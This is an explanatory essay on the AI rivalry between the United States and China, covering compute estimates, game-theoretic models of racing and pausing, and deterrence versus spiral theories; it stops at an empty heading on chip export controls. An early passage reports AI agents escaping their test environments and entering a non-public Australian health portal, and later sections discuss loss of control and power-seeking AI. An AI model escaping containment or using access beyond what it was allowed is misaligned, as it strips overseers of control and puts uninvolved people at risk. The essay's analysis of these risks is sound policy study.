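# AI Rivalry Between States: Whether It Must Lead to Conflict, and What Justice in Innovation Requires

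## The question, the rivalry and the basic terms

Rivalry between states over artificial intelligence (AI) is the competition to build, own and use the most capable AI systems. The main rivals at the end of 2026 are the United States and China, whose presidents discussed AI at two summits that autumn. American officials usually describe the competition as a contest with a winner. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar language from both parties in Congress and from industry lobbyists. Many scholars fear that a contest on those terms will make war more likely.

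That fear raises the empirical question of whether competition in AI makes conflict between states more likely and, if so, whether the rivals can avoid it. There is also the normative question (one about what people ought to do) of what just states and the companies that develop AI owe to everyone else.

An answer to the empirical question leaves the normative one open. Suppose the United States and China compete for thirty years without armed conflict. The gains may still go to two countries and a handful of companies, while people elsewhere bear part of the danger. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments. Among other places, they got into a non-public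 Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Australians bore a risk from tests they had no say in, even though no state had attacked another.

Even if racing does raise the chance of war, it does not follow that a government must stop. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and someone who shares that fear may accept some added risk of war, as states do whenever they arm against an invader. Whether accepting that risk is right depends on what it would help protect and who would bear it.

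Fair sharing does not guarantee peace. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, worries less about war between great powers than about advanced AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, spreading the technology widely could be both generous and dangerous. The two questions are connected in one way, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If conflict were unavoidable, it would make no sense to blame leaders for failing to avoid it.

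### Terms

An AI race is a competition in which states or firms speed up AI development for fear that a rival will get there first. A company is racing if it drops a month of safety tests because it expects a rival's launch, but not if it releases a model early because customers are waiting. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made a government's case for speed when he ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems. He said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match those of the people using it.

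Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's o1, the company's first model to reason at length before answering, was frontier AI in September 2024 but is far behind the frontier now. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best scientists, generals and lawyers at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it does only one thing. US officials have also used "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI in general, so an official statement about SI may not refer to superhuman systems.

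Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. If an automated air-defense battery fires on a patrol plane that has strayed over a border, and the state that owns the plane bombs the battery, the conflict has escalated twice, though perhaps nobody decided on the first step.

In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the American defense analyst Paul Scharre (2021) gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither side gained much by it.

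Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain from it, as a nuclear-armed state does when it promises to retaliate. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. They distinguish it from deterrence by denial, which means making an attack look unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening or hiding a data center. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that punishment works badly against cyberattacks and sabotage because the victim may never learn who was responsible.

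A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave. It holds, with or without a treaty, because others will object or retaliate when someone breaks it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty binding on the nuclear powers forbids it outright. Many scholars credit a norm for part of that restraint.

Distributive justice concerns how people ought to share benefits and burdens. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports, based on satellite images, that whole villages were cleared for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. One such question is whether the villagers have a claim to some of the data center's earnings, beyond the price of their houses. Another is whether a country with no data centers has a claim to a drug that AI designed elsewhere.

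### The balance at the end of 2026

American companies' best AI models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though the exact gap depends on how it is measured.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent count of how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and China's strongest models are open-weight. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that compares AI systems across years, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's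 Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until the next release, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

Other measures produce different results. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models on its own index in the first part of 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the new Chinese model ranked second worldwide on a different index on its release day, with 55 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading American models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Part of the disagreement may come from models that nobody outside a company can test, since, as Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

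The gap in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is much wider. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak number of operations per second, at low numerical precision, by that of the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia sold in 2023. By this measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 equal about 2.5 each.

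Outsiders cannot count the chips at Horinger directly, so Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, estimated the number using high-resolution satellite images. They used the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings had cooling dense enough for AI servers, and three of those seemed to be running, because the images showed colored artifacts left by moving fans. From the dates when the buildings opened and Huawei's chip sales about four months before each date, they estimated that there were about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

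Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have only an eighth as much as Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites that the researchers examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a fifth AI building should open.

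National estimates are a better guide than one pair of buildings, and they also put the United States ahead. Wang estimates that it has roughly seven times China's compute, and Parrack about nine times. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because researchers cannot run every experiment in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart may do research only 1.9 times as fast. But the capacity to run finished systems does grow in proportion to compute. If China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI in offices, factories and armies, and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

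China has more room to grow in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a power boom that could help it narrow the gap with the US. Chips are the harder constraint. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

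Several other states matter because the two rivals depend on them or because they already use AI in war. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC produced about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of finished chips, that reached Huawei through a proxy company in breach of US export controls. RAND estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s, some twelve times what Horinger runs. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's, and Arbel and Tokson write that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can select and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

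### How AI differs from battleships and missiles

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear missiles. Governments ordered these weapons, which had no civilian use, and spies could count them. AI is developed largely without government orders, has civilian uses, and is harder for spies to count.

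Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed war mostly by changing the rest of society. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufactures rose from about a quarter to 62 percent, while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent and India's from about a quarter to under 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. If AI follows that pattern, the country that uses it in hospitals and factories may gain more military strength in the long run than the country that first uses it in weapons. A country also could not ask its rival to give up AI as it might ask for fewer warships, because the request would cover much of a modern economy.

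Companies build most AI, and they build it for profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that the leading firms do not make weapons and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. Companies also pursue profit across national borders. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

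Counting is difficult even for specialists. Horinger's location is well known, yet the highest figure in the estimate based on satellite imagery is nearly four times the lowest. Software is harder still. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which needs distinctive plants that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would need deep access to a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

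Ideas in AI also spread quickly. OpenAI kept quiet about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often helps competitors advance too. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and chip-printing machines, where the advantage lies in factories and unwritten skills. The 2026 figures show both patterns, with China months behind in models, which spread like ideas, and far behind in compute, which depends on factories.

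### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre thinks the AI rivalry is not an arms race. He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 described an arms race as abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defense policies. Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet these last two conditions, but not the condition on spending. Wallace put normal growth in defense budgets at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. A budget doubles in about fifteen years at the normal rate and in about three at 25 percent.

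Military AI spending was tiny by that standard. Bloomberg Government found $5 billion of AI-related research in the US defense budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organization can absorb the technology.

Wallace's test concerns growth, and this figure is only a share. Still, it supports Scharre's conclusion about defense budgets as a whole, because if the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in a single year, its total spending would have risen by less than one percent. But the figure covers only military spending, so it leaves out Huawei's site at Horinger, which alone has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than all the AI research that Bloomberg found in the American defense budget for 2020. Scharre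 answers that most private investment does not go into weapons, so including it would make the word "arms" fit even worse. That answer holds only if civilian and military AI are separate, which Vaynman and Volpe deny. There is no AI arms race by Wallace's definition, but that definition considers only military budgets, and civilian spending may also add to military strength.

Scharre sees dangers in the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma. One of his worries is that militaries will field AI before testing it properly, as they have done with other machines. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the US program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect because it was behind schedule. The same effect later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. In a TIME profile, Scharre also worried that a lack of regulation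 and treaties could lead to a real arms race.

Arbel and Tokson go further and object to the word "race" itself, because a race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, and they see none in AI. They argue that the United States could not achieve a lasting victory without conquering China or permanently crippling its research. The best argument against them is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would compound a small lead into a large one. They reply that returns in technology usually diminish and that chips and power would soon limit progress. Much of the dispute over how dangerous the rivalry is depends on whether this forecast is correct. But an AI race in the sense defined above does not need a finish line, because two governments can hurry out of fear of each other without one.

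The two lawyers also think that talk of a race helps create one, because each side reads the other's hurry as a sign of hostile intent. This mechanism is plausible, but they do not measure it. Officials used the phrase "arms race" before they thought it accurate. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, called for more American investment in AI, saying, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it."

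## When it pays rival states to race and when to stop

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense, though it cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do. People who call an AI race inevitable are usually thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. According to much of the recent formal work, that is the wrong game, or the right one only if governments think a disaster would be unlikely or mild.

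### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual argument for an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) In the dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. In each cell of the table, state A's payoff comes first and state B's second.

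| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

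Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence presents states with a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. These are their payoffs, with A's again first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to hold back if the other state does, for a payoff of 10 instead of 2, but it still does best to race if the other state races, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Both states racing and neither racing are therefore both equilibria, and both states prefer the second. Neither would want to break an agreement not to race if it trusted the other to keep it.

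*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both face a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and that a country accelerating alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. It gains 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, before counting the added risk. If the expected harm from that risk is 1 for each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 1.5, they are in a coordination game. People who accept this reasoning can therefore still disagree about which game a race is, because they estimate the prize and the risk differently.

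### Why teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

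A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such teams have a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth the team's safety level, because that is the probability that its AI works. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the chance that those wins end in disaster also rises by 0.01. The cut benefits the team as long as safety is above one half, so both teams settle at one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety.

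Letting the two hostile teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety that it would otherwise lack. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead. If it keeps its safety at 0.5, the runner-up will drop to just under 0.3 to overtake it, since it gets nothing if it loses. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent.

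This result has exceptions. Full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down considerably. The result is still worrying because rivals can now compare their released models on public indexes within days.

### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice that a government might recognize. Each of two states either races toward superintelligence or pauses. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Four variables determine which choice is better:

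- the capability gap, Δ, which is 0 when the states are level
- the winner's advantage, W, which is how much better off the winner is than the loser, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which blurs the link between being ahead and winning

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

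P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Racing against a paused rival gives a state a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a racing state. For either state, let P be its chance of winning when both make the same choice. Its chance rises to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)) if it races alone, and falls to P / (P + (1 − P)e^B) if it alone pauses. Its expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

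where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ its rival's. The first bracket covers its own win, which is either safe and worth 1 or a catastrophe costing C. The second does the same for the rival's win, which is worth only 1 − W if it is safe.

Now take two equal states, so that P is 0.5, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The boost is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5, and a state that races alone wins 81.76 percent of the time. Suppose the rival pauses:

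- Pausing pays 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- Racing pays 0.8176 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.6949 − 0.1226C.

If the rival pauses, pausing and racing have equal payoffs when C, the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, is 0.1949/0.1226, or 1.59. Above that value, a state should pause too. If the rival races, the payoff is 0.1824 − 0.1226C for pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C for racing, so pausing is better only when C is above 8.86.

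These thresholds separate three of the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues describe. When C is below 1.59, both states race (Preemption). When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in the coordination game (Trust), and either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last. When C is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony).

The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. Suppose one state leads by 0.2. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a leader that pauses stays slightly ahead of a racing laggard and wins 62 percent of the time. The leader does better by pausing once C passes 1.35. The laggard would win 12 percent of the time if both paused and 38 percent if it alone raced, and it does better by racing until C reaches 3.56. Between those values of C, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

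A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty leaves more room for a pause. For equal states, the thresholds are:

| | C above which to pause if the rival pauses | C above which to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

When W is small, a state has less to gain by winning and less to fear from losing. If σ is 0.1 and W is below about 0.39, a state should pause if its rival does, even if C is zero, because a state whose AI fails still loses the prize. An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would work partly by lowering W.

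Uncertainty helps because racing improves a state's chances less when luck matters more. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how easily luck can overturn a lead. They describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it.

### How much trust a pause needs

Advocates of racing, as Katzke and Futerman describe them, believe that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this. Without those beliefs, there is no reason to rush. But the same beliefs are also reasons to fear a race. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to attack first. AI that could beat every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and it could outpace all competitors only by improving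 too fast for anyone to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded it could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. A government that believed all this would prefer that neither side raced, and would race only if it expected the other to.

One of their own examples shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It builds, because building carries the lower risk.

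On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, which they chose for illustration, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent sure that its rival will too. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give higher thresholds. For two equal states with W at 1, σ at 0.1 and C at 2, a state should hold back only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. The threshold drops to 48 percent when C is 3 and to 20 percent when C is 5, so a government that fears losing control more needs less trust in its rival.

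Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could commit itself to restraint on condition that the other does the same. A public promise would be a weak version, since a state that broke it would lose only credibility. To trust a pause, a state also needs to know whether its rival is racing. This is different from knowing how close the rival is to winning, which the 2013 model suggests can be dangerous. But in practice an inspector might struggle to learn one without the other.

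### What the winner would win

With W at 1, the loser is at the winner's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring such a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. Advanced AI might let a state dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not one that was a few months behind. Leads are also hard to keep. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, so a rival could steal the leading model. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centers. And armies would still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture.

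Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if recursive self-improvement did widen a small lead, such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no state stayed in control. That lowers the odds of collecting the prize, but doesn't shrink the prize for a state that does keep control. America's lead in compute is also much harder to steal than a model. There are good reasons to think W is below 1, but nobody has a way to measure it.

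In their payoff table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because of these doubts, and the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks. Racing and holding back are then worth the same against a rival that holds back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But this conclusion holds only narrowly. Racing is still worth 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races, so on these numbers a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claims that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

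Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead so that it could use some of it to work on safety. The Subversion case partly supports him, because a leader with a big enough margin can pause even while the laggard races. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that his plan assumes that China would not attack before the lead was secure and that Washington would use the lead for safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

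They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. In 2025, however, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this was a company's plan, not the government's. Whether China is racing matters because, in the worked case, a state should pause once C reaches 1.59 if its rival is pausing, but only once C reaches 8.86 if its rival is racing.

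### How far to trust the models

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state still wins even when both pause, so their "pause" resembles slow and careful development more than a halt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which nobody builds anything during a mutual pause. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building, a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent makes the pause stable. Fear of losing does not change that threshold, because a state cannot lose the race if its rival has really stopped. A treaty that only slowed development would leave that fear in place.

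The 15 percent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the risk is 5 percent, the lower threshold in the worked case rises from 1.59 to 2.93. If it is 30 percent, that threshold falls to 0.58, but the upper one rises from 8.86 to 21.3. This happens because a single number stands for both danger and speed, which makes a more reckless rival also a faster one, although in reality skipping a safety test may save very little time.

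Governments act on the C they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think it is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month halt to the largest training runs, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. This is weak evidence of how the people who would decide perceive C. President Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, Rendall and colleagues report.

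The two governments may also disagree about C. In the worked case, a government that estimates C at 1 races whatever happens, while one that estimates it at 10 pauses whatever happens. The less worried state then races alone, even if neither is ahead in capability.

Roussel and colleagues admit that two players and two options are a simplification. They expect a pause to be viable in fewer cases when there are more players, as in the 2013 model. Companies do most of the work of building AI, but they appear in the model only as part of a state. A third option, to keep developing but spend more on safety, might suit a government that would never agree to stop completely.

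States can also change course. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns along the way. Restraint can last even when a single choice would favor racing, provided that steady development yields higher returns in the meantime and AGI still seems far off. As AGI gets closer, those interim returns count for less and the temptation to race grows. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his basic game between the United States and China, the stable outcome is mutual sabotage, and repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared risks, such as misaligned or widely spread AI.

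The one-shot models leave out cheating by assuming that a state that says it will pause does so. Abraham and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation works only if a country can detect its rival's defection. Even imperfect verification could be enough, though. Suppose inspections left each of the two equal states 70 percent sure that the other was complying. A government that put C at 2 would still race, because it would need to be 79 percent sure, but one that put C at 3 would keep to the pause.

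## Whether getting ahead deters a rival or alarms it

A government deciding whether to race must guess how its rival will react. A visible lead might persuade the rival to back down, or frighten it into going faster. American strategists argued over much the same choice during the Cold War, and the political scientist Robert Jervis framed the two main answers the way they are usually stated. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he illustrates them with the two world wars.

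### Two accounts of how wars start

In the deterrence model, weakness invites aggression. Britain tried to conciliate Germany in the 1930s, taking full account of Germany's supposed security needs, and war followed in 1939. In the spiral model, each state arms to protect itself, takes the other's arms as proof of hostility, and arms again, so precautions provoke aggression. The usual example is 1914, though Jervis warns that its history is ambiguous and fiercely disputed among scholars.

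*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for an American foreign policy course on MIT OpenCourseWare, attributes much of the conflict in both models to misjudgment. In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival hoping for better behavior and gets worse behavior. Its officials believe that circumstances forced them to act harshly and assume that the rival knows this, so they mistake the rival's anger for malice. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work. When the government later decides to stand firm, the rival doesn't believe it will.

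Spirals can also occur without any mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a kind in which states knowingly enter a security dilemma.

If the deterrence model holds for AI, China will take fewer risks, over Taiwan for instance, as the American lead grows. A concession, such as permission to buy better chips, will bring new demands. If the spiral model holds, a growing American lead will bring bigger Chinese programs, more secrecy and retaliation, while a concession will reduce tension. The best available evidence is therefore what China does just after the United States tightens or loosens its policy. That is hard to interpret, because Beijing may already have planned the same steps. Records of what Chinese leaders told each other would help more, but outsiders rarely see them.

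The handout also lists conditions that favor firmness. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong and when what it wants would help it take more. Both conditions hold for selling chips to China, since a chip sold this year can still train models next year. Firmness is also safer against a state that knows it is the aggressor or whose claims are illegitimate. But a state that sincerely believes in its claims may react badly to a firm refusal, and Beijing gives every sign of believing in its claim to Taiwan, so the handout's conditions don't clearly favor either firmness or concessions toward China.

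### The argument for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who proposed using part of an American lead for safety work, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought Washington could also oversee an international safety regime from that position of strength. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI by developing it quickly and keeping key chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. In time, even its adversaries might prefer sharing those benefits to continuing the contest. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference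 to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

American policy has followed a similar line. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company, like Amodei's, stands to gain from such a policy, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

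The argument for a lead is strongest against a unilateral pause. If the United States paused and China did not, the United States would lose its lead and its influence over how anyone used the technology. Advocates of a lead can therefore agree that a mutual pause would be best and still reject a unilateral one.

Jervis noticed in the nuclear case, however, that what makes a state's threats credible also alarms its adversary. A state's threats are more credible if it can carry them out and still protect its own population, which is easiest when its adversary's missiles are vulnerable. But an adversary with vulnerable missiles has more reason to fear a first strike. AI that could find China's submarines would make American threats more credible but also make China more afraid of a first strike.

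The end of the Cold War is also an awkward model for the strategy. Jervis, writing while Mikhail Gorbachev was reforming the Soviet Union, thought that changes inside the country had done more for arms control than shifts in the balance of power. An advocate of Amodei's strategy could reply that outside pressure helped bring about those changes. But the United States had led in wealth and much of technology for decades before Gorbachev, and some very dangerous crises still occurred during that time.

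### The argument against racing

Rendall and colleagues' argument mostly follows the spiral model. They think an American race to superintelligence would risk China overtaking the United States, war between the two countries, and humans losing control of AI.

An AI race would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which could lead to war. Because AI is hard to count and test, each government might overestimate its own strength, and both could enter a war expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A government that expected its rival to pull far ahead might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would do this today, partly because most would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would worry more if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

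They think loss of control could be the worst of the three. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time and money for preventing loss of control, and secrecy would make it harder for the two countries to do safety research together. More competitors also mean more chances for someone to be reckless. If five laboratories each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to run, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 41 percent.

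The risk of being overtaken is a weaker argument against racing, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too. It counts against racing only if American haste would speed up a rival that would otherwise go slowly. The argument therefore depends largely on whether Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is racing. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

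They limit this claim to what China says and does in public, which would look much the same if China had a secret program. They also cite US exports of H200 chips, but that evidence is weaker now because Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, the month after their paper appeared.

One of their proposals would make sense in either model. The United States could work on making AI safe and share the results, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, and sharing this work neither threatens the rival nor looks like surrender. But some safety research also makes AI more useful, so a government may not want to share all of it.

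### Chip export controls

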